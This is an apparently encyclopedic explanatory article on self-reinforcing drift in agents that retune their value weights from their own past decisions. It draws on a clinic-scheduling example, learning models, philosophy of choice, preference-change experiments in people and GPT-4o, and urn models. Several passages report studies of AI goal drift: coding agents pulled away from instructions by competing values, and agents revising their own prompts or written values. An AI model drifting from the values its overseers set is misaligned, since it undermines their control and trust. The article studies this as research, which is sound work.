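# Self-reinforcing drift in agents that retune their value weights from their own decisions

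## How an agent can retune its own value weights

Self-reinforcing drift can arise in any agent that weighs several values against each other and adjusts the weights based on its past choices, because each adjustment affects the next choice. For example, a software agent that schedules operations at a clinic might weigh how urgent a patient's condition is against how long the patient has already waited. When these considerations favour different patients, the agent picks one and then adjusts the weight on urgency, raising it slightly if it chose the more urgent patient and lowering it slightly if it chose the one who had waited longer.

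Hospitals already use similar priority scores, without the last step. Valente, Testi and colleagues (2009), in *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery*, described a system at a hospital in Genoa that multiplies each patient's days on the list by an urgency coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for a patient with no pain or disability, whom the hospital aims to treat within 360 days, and 12 for a patient whose disease might progress fast, whom it aims to treat within 30 days. After 10 days, the second patient has a score of 120, ahead of someone in the first group who has waited 100 days. Powers, McGree and colleagues (2023), in *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, asked Australian clinicians to choose between pairs of hypothetical patients, about 17 choices for each type of operation. An algorithm then calculated the weight of each clinical factor from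 those choices.

In both systems, people supply the weights and the software applies them. But the Australian method is close to the clinic agent because it infers weights from choices. If the scoring software answered the trade-off questions itself and recomputed the weights from its own answers, it would form a closed loop. A designer could have decent reasons for building such a loop, because past decisions are easy to collect and consulting them helps an agent treat like cases alike.

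### Weights, choice, record, update

A value weight is a number that represents how much one value counts against another when they conflict. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on urgency, and let 1 − w be the weight on waiting time.

Suppose the agent rates urgency and waiting time from 0 to 1 and adds the ratings using these weights. One patient is more urgent by U, and the other has waited longer by T. The urgent patient goes first when wU > (1 − w)T, or equivalently when w is greater than T/(U + T), the case's break-even weight. With U = 0.6 and T = 0.2, the break-even weight is 0.25, so even an agent that gives waiting time more weight than urgency can take the urgent patient first. With U = 0.2 and T = 0.6, the urgent patient goes first only if w is above 0.75.

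The next case is unpredictable, so a given weight w determines only the probability that the agent sides with urgency. This probability, f(w), is called the response function. For the clinic agent, it is the share of contested cases whose break-even weight is below w. If break-even weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then f(w) = w. Response functions arise differently in other agents (a language model that samples its answers adds further randomness), but the drift model depends only on the probability.

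After each contested case the agent writes down c, which is 1 if urgency prevailed and 0 if waiting time did. The list of these entries is its decision history. A retuning rule then turns the history into a new weight. In the basic model the rule is

new weight = w + s(c − w)

where s, the step size, sets how far one decision moves the weight. A decision for urgency takes w a fraction s of the way to 1, and a decision for waiting time takes it the same fraction of the way to 0.

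*A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) used linear updates like this equation to describe learning from trial to trial, with applications that included rats in a T-shaped maze and dogs in avoidance training. *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models I* (Karlin, 1953) recast their model as a particle that jumps about on the interval from 0 to 1. *Limiting Distributions for Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models* (Norman, 1966) allowed the upward and downward steps to differ in size; setting them equal gives the rule above. The updated quantity in these papers is the probability of a response, whereas in the clinic it is a weight that f converts into a probability.

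Five decisions are enough to show the loop. Suppose the agent starts at w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, and f(w) = w.

| Case | Weight before | Chance of siding with urgency | What prevails | c | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% | urgency | 1 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 55% | urgency | 1 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 60% | waiting time | 0 | 0.536 |
| 4 | 0.536 | 54% | urgency | 1 | 0.582 |
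| 5 | 0.582 | 58% | urgency | 1 | 0.624 |

The agent began evenly balanced and now has a 62% chance of siding with urgency in the next contested case, because a run of earlier cases happened to come out in favor of urgency. The mix of patients has not changed, and no one has given the agent a reason to care more about urgency.

The final weight depends on the order of the decisions. It would have been 0.639 if the one decision for waiting time had come first, and 0.605 if it had come last. With the step size fixed at 0.1, an old decision loses a tenth of its remaining influence with each new one, so its influence halves after about seven further decisions. The step size can also shrink with each decision. If the five steps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, every decision counts equally, the starting weight counts as two earlier decisions (one each way), and the same five choices give 5/7, or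 0.714, in any order. Mathematicians study this version as an urn that gains a ball with every draw.

Averaged over the cases that might come next, the weight changes by s(f(w) − w), so it tends to rise when f(w) is larger than w and fall when f(w) is smaller. A weight where f(w) equals w is a fixed point. The retuning rule leaves it unchanged on average, though any single decision still moves it.

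### Convergence, lock-in and drift

In this invented example, two copies of the agent start at the same weight and serve clinics with the same mix of patients, so any difference between them is due to chance. Their paths below show what the three terms mean.

| Behaviour | Copy | Start | After 10 decisions | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
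| Convergence | B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lock-in | A | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lock-in | B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drift | A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Drift | B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Convergence means the agent settles on the same weights whatever its early decisions were. Lock-in means it settles on weights that depend on early chance and are then hard to change. Drift is a change in the weights that no new reason or information explains.

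Drift is the movement of a weight, and lock-in is where that movement ends. The shift from 0.5 to 0.624 in the worked example already counts as drift. Convergence doesn't show that a weight is good, because both copies might settle at 0.95 and leave people with minor conditions waiting for years.

Convergence and lock-in are hard to tell apart in practice. Copy A's weight looks equally steady in the convergence rows and the lock-in rows from the thousandth decision on, and we can only distinguish the two cases by looking at the second copy. A real clinic has only one agent with one history. To learn whether that agent's steady weight is an accident, someone would have to rerun the agent from the start or know enough about f to work out where else the weight could have settled.

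The usual term in AI safety, "goal drift", is broader. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use it for any unanticipated change in an agent's goals, including cases where something the agent first pursued as a means becomes an end in itself. They point out that such changes require agents that keep adapting after training, which the clinic agent does in about the simplest way possible.

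### What the outcome turns on

Karlin warned that the long-run behaviour of these models "depends very sensitively" on the assumptions about the moves and their probabilities. In the clinic, f gives the probabilities, and its shape depends on the patients. Suppose the weight stands at 0.7. If most contested cases are finely balanced, with break-even weights near 0.5, the agent may side with urgency 85% of the time, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight then rises by 0.015 per case on average. If most cases are lopsided, with break-even weights close to 0 or 1, the agent may side with urgency only 55% of the time, and the weight falls by the same amount. The same retuning rule can therefore strengthen a lean towards urgency at one clinic and weaken it at another. The long-run behaviour also depends on whether f ever reaches 0 or 1. Norman analysed only response functions that stay strictly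 between the two, which describe an agent that always has some chance of deciding either way.

The step size determines how long the weight stays easy to change. A fixed step leaves it as easy to move after ten thousand decisions as after ten, while a shrinking step gives early decisions the most influence. The textbook section *13.3 Temporal Differences* favors a constant step in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, because later estimates are more accurate than earlier ones and so should count for more. However, with a constant step the estimate never settles on the average of a variable sequence. The argument for a constant step is weaker for value weights, because the clinic agent's latest decision may be no wiser than its first.

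The weight also depends on which cases the agent logs. Suppose that passing over someone who has waited longer requires a written note, so the agent logs every decision for urgency but only half of its decisions for waiting time. With f(w) = w, complete logging would leave the weight unchanged on average. With the uneven logging, an agent at w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 gains an average of 0.0125 per case, entirely because of which decisions it logs. Selection can also happen earlier, when the agent picks what to work on. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) models an agent whose preferences among questions change only through the questions it pursued and resolved.

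Finally, the loop may take in outside information. The clinic's director could set a reference weight of 0.6 and have every update also move w slightly towards it. A signal from outside the decision history that pulls the weights towards a reference is called an anchor. Measured outcomes, such as how many patients got worse while they waited, can also provide outside information.

### Two things the loop resembles

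Learning about facts often uses the same arithmetic. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes two update rules for a person playing slot machines. The first moves the estimated value of a machine towards the payout it just gave. The second, the "choice kernel", moves a tally for each machine towards 1 if the player chose it and towards 0 if not, regardless of the payout. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) applies the second rule to mice that tend to repeat their lever presses, and its equation matches the clinic agent's term for term.

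The two rules differ in where the new number comes from. A payout comes from the machine, so it can prove the player wrong in a way that a record of the player's own choice cannot. If the clinic agent finds out that hernia patients deteriorate faster than it had assumed, it should raise their urgency ratings, and they will get earlier slots without any change to w. Changing w because of what the agent decided last week is a different operation. A choice kernel only makes the player more likely to pick the same machine again, whereas a new w also applies to patients the agent has never seen.

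Other people can also change an agent's values. A director who resets w from 0.5 to 0.7 does so openly, but pressure can be less open. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents by giving them an instruction and then exposing them to code comments that gave reasons against it based on a competing value, such as security or privacy. Outside pressure can also combine with the agent's own retuning. If a relative talks the clinic agent into one exception, the retuning rule carries part of that influence into every later case.

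### Where such loops occur

Few deployed systems store a single number called w, but several kinds have the same circular structure. Agents with a memory read their own earlier output as input, and *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of one wordy reply that becomes a precedent for more. In some forms of self-training, a language model answers a question several times and the training process rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so the model is trained towards the answer it already favours. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses one such method. Other agents edit their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let language models draft, test and adopt new versions of their standing prompt. In one experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could revise their written values at each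 round of work and carry the revisions into the next.

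## What a past choice says about an agent's values

After one decision for the more urgent patient, the clinic agent raises its weight on urgency from 0.5 to 0.55. Whether this is sensible depends on how the decision relates to the right weight. On the discovery view, the right weight already existed, and the decision is noisy evidence of what it is. On the construction view, nothing had yet settled how much urgency should count against waiting time, and the agent helped to settle it by deciding, much as a court ruling can settle a point that the law had left open.

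The arithmetic is the same on both views. But if the correct weight already existed and the agent had to discover it, moving the weight to 0.55 without new evidence is an error. If the agent is constructing the weight, there was no earlier true value to get wrong, and the move may be legitimate, provided the agent has the authority to decide the weight, which the clinic's director might well deny.

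The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Weighing Reasons* defines a reason's weight as how much that reason directly matters from some standpoint, such as morality or prudence, and distinguishes this from the weighing a person does while deliberating. If morality fixes how much urgency matters, an agent's choices can reflect that weight well or badly but cannot set it. The entry also notes that philosophers disagree about whether weights have precise numerical values. The construction view starts from the possibility that they don't.

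### Choices as evidence

An agent's choices can be good evidence of its values to an outside observer. Suppose the observer watches an agent whose weight is fixed but hidden, with f(w) = w, and initially considers every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely. After four decisions for urgency and one for waiting time, the observer's best estimate of the weight is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.714. The clinic agent reached the same number from the same five decisions when its step size shrank. That version of the retuning rule therefore correctly estimates another agent's fixed weight, and the Australian researchers who inferred weights from clinicians' choices used the same basic idea.

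It stops being correct when the agent applies it to itself. The clinic agent can look up its own weight, and each decision follows from that weight and the facts of the case. Say w is 0.6, and the agent is unsure whether the right weight is 0.4 or 0.8. It had a 60% chance of siding with urgency if the right weight is 0.4, and also a 60% chance if the right weight is 0.8, because the right weight played no part in the decision except through w. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then leaves everything where it was:

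P(right weight is 0.8, given w and the decision) = P(right weight is 0.8, given w)

The double-counting objection is that a decision produced by the weight w adds no independent evidence for w, because whatever the agent once knew about the right weight is already in w.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) raises a related objection to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that if a pear and a banana cannot be compared, wanting the pear can still make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want was relevant to the choice, the comparison already included it, so using it again to decide counts it twice. If the want was not relevant, bringing it in changes the question.

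When f(w) = w, the clinic agent's weight doesn't move on average, but individual decisions still move it. At a weight of 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, each decision moves it by 0.05, up or down with equal probability. These random moves increase the expected squared distance between the estimate and the right weight, wherever the estimate began. If f(w) is larger than w, the updates also push the weight upward on average.

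The objection is weaker for agents that can't read their own weights. A person has no number to look up, and a language model's priorities are spread across a huge number of parameters, so both can learn about themselves from their past choices. An agent that finds it has sided with urgency in 70% of cases has learned something about its current weights, but it hasn't found a reason to go to 75%. It could reasonably correct a written statement of its values to match its practice, but if the corrected statement then influences its decisions, the agent is back in the self-reinforcing loop.

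### When a decision brings in something new

The best reply to the double-counting objection is that deliberation can involve more than applying the current weights. While considering a patient who has waited eleven months, the agent might come across evidence that long waits lead people to give up on treatment. Nobody thought of this when setting w. If it tips the decision towards waiting time, the decision contains information that w lacked.

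How much the agent can learn from a past choice depends on what it logs. Suppose the agent thinks the right weight on urgency is equally likely to be high or low. In nine cases out of ten, nothing new comes up, and its current weight gives it a 60% chance of siding with urgency. In the tenth, a new consideration settles the decision. That consideration favors urgency 80% of the time if the right weight is high and 40% if it is low.

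Overall, the agent then sides with urgency 62% of the time if the right weight is high and 58% if it is low. A log that contains only the verdict "urgency" raises the probability of a high weight from 50% to just under 52%. If the log also shows that a new consideration decided the case, the probability rises to 67%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the consideration, but the basic retuning rule uses only the verdict, so it moves the weight by the same amount whether or not the agent learned anything.

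So the reply holds only under three fairly demanding conditions. The consideration must bear on how the two values compare in general, since a fact about one patient belongs in that patient's ratings. It must also be new, because w already reflects anything the designers took into account when they set it. And the agent must have been about as likely to find the consideration if it had pointed the other way. An agent that mostly looks for arguments for the option it already prefers will mostly find those, so its search will repeat the influence of the old weight.

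Even when all of this is true, the agent should count the consideration only once. If it revises w because of what it learned and then again because of how it decided, it is double counting.

### Nozick's proposal that deciding bestows weight

The construction view escapes the objection because it doesn't treat the decision as evidence. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed a version of it in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) while looking for an account of free will. Selim Berker's lecture notes for Harvard's *Phil. 169* (2019) go through the argument. Nozick worried that if earlier causes or chance determine what we do, we don't originate our actions and are merely places where things happen.

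Nozick proposed that reasons don't come with precise weights, and that a person choosing between two acts at least sometimes gives them their weights in the course of deciding. He described this as "assigning" weights rather than discovering them. On the ordinary picture, the person considers the reasons for each act, finds out which reasons weigh more, and acts on those.

In his account, a person can decide how heavily a reason counts, but not whether something counts as a reason at all. The bestowed weights are definite enough to give one option more support than another, though they are not exact quantities. They carry over because a decision sets a precedent for later ones.

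Suppose someone keeps a promise to help a friend move house instead of resting. On Nozick's account, accepting the promise as a reason caused that person to help. If they had decided to rest, accepting tiredness as a reason would have caused them to rest. Either act would have a cause, but nothing beforehand determined which cause would operate.

One objection is that this makes the choice random. Nozick answered that no act has a fixed probability before the person decides. That answer doesn't apply to the clinic agent, because its response function gives each act a fixed probability before it decides. Its decisions therefore fail Nozick's test for being more than chance.

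A decision could also be arbitrary without being random. On this point Nozick introduced the idea of a self-subsuming decision, which falls under the rule that it creates. Such a decision bestows weights that support a general principle, and the principle then calls for both the act and the bestowing of those weights. For instance, the clinic might adopt the principle "in every choice, including the choice of weights, do what most helps the sickest patients". This principle favours both the urgent patient and giving urgency a heavy weight.

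But rival decisions can pass the same test. The clinic could instead adopt "in every choice, including the choice of weights, do what most helps those who have waited longest". That principle supports both treating the longest-waiting patient first and putting a heavy weight on waiting time. Each policy supports its own adoption, so that support gives no reason to choose one over the other. An agent that retunes towards either policy could become stable and fully endorse that policy, even if it got there because of an early accident.

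Berker's notes raise this problem of rivals, along with the question of what Nozick would say about choices that are not self-subsuming. Nozick himself eventually rejected the proposal. He doubted that a bestowal of weight is nonarbitrary and nonrandom just because it is self-subsuming.

Berker has a more basic worry about what causes the act. If the reason itself is the cause, then the fact that someone made a promise has to cause them to keep it, and it is unclear how such a fact could. People who act on false beliefs also couldn't act freely, because the supposed fact doesn't exist and can't cause anything. Suppose the cause is instead the person's acceptance of the reason. If nothing caused that acceptance, the account contains an uncaused cause. If something did, the account needs another free weighting to explain the first, and another to explain that, unless self-subsumption somehow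 ends the regress.

The causal question is easy for software, because the stored weight and the ratings produce the decision. The regress becomes a practical question about who chose the retuning rule. A designer chose the clinic agent's rule, so the weights the agent bestows depend on a choice it never made.

Even someone who accepts Nozick's proposal would have trouble using it to justify the basic retuning rule. Suppose the agent's first close case sets a precedent that urgency counts for slightly more than waiting time. In the next nine cases the agent applies the precedent, and urgency wins each time. Those nine decisions follow the precedent without setting a new one, so they provide no ground for making urgency heavier still. Yet the basic rule raises the weight after every one of them. From 0.55, with a step size of 0.1, nine straight decisions for urgency take it to 0.83. (An agent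 that knows its decisions will become precedents might also choose with an eye to the precedent, which raises separate problems.)

### Chang on commitment in hard choices

Ruth Chang defends a different construction view, which applies only to hard choices. In a hard choice, each option is better in some respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good.

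Suppose that lemon sorbet tastes neither better nor worse to you than apple pie. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, would make it better than the sorbet. But you may still find the pie with cream neither better nor worse than the sorbet, even though it is clearly better than the plain pie. In that case, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally good. According to Chang, they are comparable, but they differ in quality in a way that favours neither.

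When options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one of them. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else in the same position can commit to the financial security of law. Chang calls the reasons that existed beforehand "given" reasons and the new ones "will-based" reasons.

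The main example in Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* is commitment to a loved one. A promise activates a reason through the existing norm that people should do what they promise. Chang argues that a commitment cannot work like that, and that the will itself is the source of the new reason. Many philosophers find this mysterious, and in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* Chang asks how we can create reasons just by willing them.

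If Chang is right, some choices change how much a consideration counts for the person choosing. But the view supports much less retuning than the clinic agent performs. New reasons can appear only when the given reasons are on a par. If one patient is in danger and the other has waited two days longer, the given reasons settle the case, and the decision should not alter the weights. The given reasons also limit what a person can commit to. The basic retuning rule has no such limit and could raise the weight on urgency from 0.5 to 0.95.

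Commitments also differ from precedents in that they need not depend on what the person did before, and the person can withdraw one a moment later. Nozick's bestowed weights carry forward by default, whereas on Chang's account a past commitment does not bind someone who no longer stands behind it. A history of decisions would therefore be a poor guide to that person's current commitments.

An agent can also make a hard choice without committing to anything. Chang calls this drifting, which is unrelated to the drift of a weight, and gives the example of going to law school because it is the path of least resistance. Drifting is also a rational response, but it creates no new reason. The clinic agent's log would record the same 1 or 0 whether the agent had committed or drifted.

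### Whether people come to prefer what they chose

People seem to retune their preferences to fit their choices. The psychologist Jack Brehm reported the first experimental evidence in 1956. People rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and rated the items again. Ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one, a pattern psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The common explanation, which Lee and Holyoak (2023) describe, is that turning down something you like causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, and you ease it by liking the thing less.

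For about fifty years psychologists treated this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that the design would produce spreading even if preferences never changed. Their simplest illustration is a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The experiment used stickers and sweets, but the logic is easier to follow with fruit. Suppose a child who seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally picks the apple over the banana, then chooses between the banana and the cherry. Egan, Santos and Bloom expected the second choice to split 50–50 if the first had no effect. The children took the item they had rejected only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less.

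But the first choice is also evidence of what the child already preferred. If the child has even slight preferences, there are six possible orders of the three fruits, and picking the apple over the banana leaves three: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of them, so a child whose preferences never changed would pick the banana about a third of the time, which is close to what the researchers found.

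A similar argument applies to Brehm's design. Let d be the gap between the two items' first ratings, and let G be the gap between their second ratings, measured in the same direction. The spread is G − d for people who choose the item they first rated higher, and d − G for people who choose the other item. Chen and Risen assumed that if preferences are stable, G averages d across everybody. People who choose the higher-rated item probably like it more than their first rating suggested, so their average G is above d, and the other group's average is below d. Both groups then show a positive spread even though nobody's preferences have changed.

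Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that this theorem is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. One assumption that can fail is that G averages d. Part of a gap between two noisy ratings is due to chance and tends not to repeat, so the second gap can be smaller on average.

Chen and Risen also tested the idea directly. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints, and each chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before ranking the prints again, and half made it afterwards. The second group's choice came too late to affect their new ranking, so any spread in that group reflects only the existing preferences that the choice revealed.

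| Experiment | Students | Spread when the choice came before the second ranking | Spread when it came after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks | 0.45 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks | 1.00 |

The difference in the first experiment was not statistically significant, but the students had made a dozen choices and would take home only one of the chosen posters, so they may not have felt much need to justify the critical choice. In the second experiment, students expected to receive the print they picked, and the difference was larger but only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Among students who hadn't yet chosen, the gap between the two prints changed on average by a tenth of a rank or less in both experiments. So the assumption that can fail in the theorem was roughly true of these students.

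In the second experiment, about 0.94 ranks of spread came from discovery, or what the choice revealed about existing preferences. The remaining 1.00 may have come from construction, or the act of choosing itself. That remainder is about 0.38 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and with only 100 students, it could have been due to chance.

Later experiments suggest that it wasn't. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it. By the usual conventions this is a small to medium effect, much smaller than Brehm's design would suggest.

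Other designs avoid the problem by preventing the choice from revealing anything. In *Do decisions shape preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose without knowing what they were picking. Participants' preferences changed after these blind choices but not after a computer had decided for them. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used a trick that psychologists call choice blindness. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes led them to believe they had chosen the one they had rejected. Participants later chose these rejected faces more often and rated them more attractive.

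The participants had not chosen those faces, so a false belief about a past choice was enough to shift a later one. An error in the clinic agent's decision log would have a similar effect, because the retuning rule uses each entry whether or not it is accurate.

These effects also complicate the work of outside observers. *Does choice change preferences?* points out that preferences estimated from people's past choices can predict their choices only if those choice patterns are reasonably stable. If answering the first few questions changes what a clinician cares about, a survey partly creates the weights it is meant to measure.

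### GPT-4o's attitudes after writing an essay

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They adapted a different experiment from dissonance research, in which people write an essay for a position they don't hold and often move towards that position, mainly when they feel they chose to write the essay. Because the experimenter steers everyone in a group to the same side, the essay doesn't reveal a prior preference, so Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply.

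In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, such as overall leadership and economic effectiveness. The prompt included a request that the model give its "true perceptions" and not base its answers on the essay. Even so, compared with the unrelated essays, the favourable ones raised its ratings by d = 2.16 and the critical ones lowered them by d = 1.80.

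The second study varied the instructions across 900 runs. In half of the runs, the researchers told GPT-4o what to write. In the other half of the essay runs about Putin, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

| Essay | Shift when told what to write (d) | Shift when told it could choose (d) | Difference between the two sets of ratings (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
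| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 | 0.98 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 | 0.25 |

The shifts (Cohen's d of 1.37 to 2.75) are far larger than the average of 0.40 for people, but the two aren't directly comparable. Cohen's d divides the shift by how much the ratings vary within a group, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do, which would make d larger for the same shift in opinion.

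The researchers considered a simpler explanation. A language model predicts text from the text before it, so a favourable essay in the conversation could make favourable ratings more likely, whatever the model's attitudes. They accepted that this might explain part of the shift, particularly because GPT-4o's ratings shifted a lot even when it had no choice, which is unusual in people. But they argued that it would not explain a bigger shift when the model had a choice. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays to check whether the "chosen" ones were better. Adjusting for quality barely changed the result.

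Cummins and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, finding that an essay's slant affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written the essay. They also pointed out that small, seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. This matters for the choice effect because "choice" here is a difference in the prompt's wording. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and offered new data that they said invalidated the evidence about authorship.

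The dispute is about why the ratings moved, but an agent that reads its own record could have a problem under either explanation. If GPT-4o responds to any slanted text, its own earlier verdicts will influence it, as will anyone else's that it reads. If it responds more strongly to what it seems to have chosen, its own verdicts will influence it more than other people's. Either effect could lead an agent to retune its values even without an explicit rule for doing so, and in these experiments, telling the model to ignore the earlier text didn't prevent the shift.

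The experiments did not change GPT-4o's parameters, so the essay would not influence a new conversation that didn't include it. An agent that carries its past verdicts into every new case never starts a case without their influence.

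## When every past decision counts equally: urn models

The simplest way to carry past verdicts into new cases is to give them all equal influence, as the clinic agent does in the version with shrinking steps. Mathematicians have studied this rule for a century using models of an urn of coloured balls.

### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball (for urgency) and one black ball (for waiting time). At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls is the weight w, which is also the chance of drawing red, so the urn behaves exactly like a clinic agent with f(w) = w and step sizes of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) explains this with the example of a doctor's morning, in which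 the more infected patients the doctor has seen, the more likely the next one is to be infected.

The main theorem, which Pemantle (2007) states in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, is that the share of red balls settles at a limit, and that the limit is itself random. If the urn starts with R red and B black balls, the limit has a Beta(R, B) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

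x^(R−1) × (1 − x)^(B−1)

With one ball of each colour, this distribution is flat, so the share is as likely to settle between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.5 and 0.6. Mathematicians say the share "converges" because each run approaches some number. But different runs approach different numbers, so in the terms used here this is lock-in.

Suppose urgency wins eight of the agent's first ten contested cases. The urn now holds nine red balls and three black ones, and it behaves like a new urn that started with those contents. The final weight therefore has a Beta(9, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.75, a standard deviation of about 0.12, and a 3% chance of ending below 0.5. If urgency had won two of the first ten, the mean would be 0.25.

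The table shows an agent whose weight happens to be 0.75 at each point. The last column is based on a large number of hypothetical copies that all started from 1:1, and gives the share of the variance in their final weights that the decisions so far account for.

| Decisions so far | Standard deviation of the final weight | Variance already settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 83% |
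| 98 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 998 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

Half of the variation comes from the first two cases. A designer can reduce their influence by starting with more balls. If the urn starts with 50 red and 50 black balls, eight wins in the first ten cases move the weight only to 0.53, and the final weight varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.29. But this makes the starting weight more influential, so it helps only if the designer had good grounds for that weight.

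Any two orderings of the same decisions are equally likely in this urn. For example, the sequence urgency, urgency, waiting time has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence waiting time, urgency, urgency has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the agent's decisions have the same probabilities as those of an agent that picks a weight at random between 0 and 1 on its first day, never changes it, and decides every case independently.

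An auditor with the complete decision log but no access to the code therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had a fixed weight all along or developed one from its own decisions. No statistical test on a single log would help, however long the log.

### Friedman's urn

Suppose the clinic's director thinks the losing value deserves some credit, since it had a real claim on the case. After each decision the agent now adds a balls for the value that prevailed and b balls for the other. Bernard Friedman formulated this urn in 1949. If urgency prevails with probability w, the average share of the new balls that are red is (aw + b(1 − w))/(a + b). Subtracting w gives the average pull on the weight:

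b(1 − 2w)/(a + b)

The weight tends to rise when it is below one half and fall when it is above. David Freedman proved in 1965 that if b is greater than zero, the weight settles at exactly one half with probability 1. Pemantle remarks that many people find this counterintuitive, because it holds even if the agent adds 1,000 balls for the winner and one for the loser.

The one half comes from how the director credits wins, not from the patients. If a win for urgency added nine red balls and one black, while a win for waiting time added eight black and two red, the weight would settle at two thirds. The agent therefore converges to a value set by the crediting rule, regardless of early chance.

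It may also take a very long time. After n decisions the step size is about 1/n, so each new decision closes on average a fraction 2b/(a + b) × 1/n of the gap between the weight and one half. The gap then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2b/(a + b))

With 9:1 reinforcement the exponent is −0.2, so halving the gap takes 32 (2^5) times as many decisions. If urgency wins eight of the first ten cases, the weight is 0.735. On average it then falls to about 0.62 after 320 decisions, 0.56 after 10,000 and 0.53 after 330,000. A clinic with ten contested cases a day would need about 90 years to make 330,000 decisions.

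With 1,000:1 reinforcement, halving the gap takes about 2^500 times as many decisions, a number with 151 digits. A gap after ten decisions is still about 98% as large after a million. Two copies of this agent that drifted apart in their first week would stay apart for as long as anyone could run them, even though the theorem guarantees that they eventually converge.

### The slope test

Both urns are examples of stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro devised in 1951 for finding where an unknown function reaches a target value when every measurement of it is noisy. To see the connection, split each decision c into its average, f(w), and a random remainder that averages zero. The retuning rule becomes

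new weight = w + s(f(w) − w) + s × noise

*Stochastic approximation with random step sizes and urn models* (Gangopadhyay and Maulik, 2017) explains the two conditions the method places on step sizes. The steps must add up to infinity, or the weight could get stuck somewhere that isn't a fixed point. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise dies down. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions. Steps of 1/n² shrink too fast, so the weight could get stuck anywhere. With a fixed step, the noise never dies down, which leads to the quite different behaviour described in the next section.

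With steps of 1/n, the noise matters less and less, and the weight comes to follow a smooth path, dw/dt = f(w) − w, where t is the logarithm of the number of decisions. The agent therefore gets as far along its path between decisions 10 and 100 as between decisions 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is why Friedman's urn is so slow.

*A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980) shows where the weight w can settle when an urn gains a red ball with probability f(w), for any continuous response function f. The weight always settles at a fixed point of f. If f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the weight has a positive chance of settling at any fixed point where the slope of f is less than 1, and no chance of settling at one where the slope is greater than 1.

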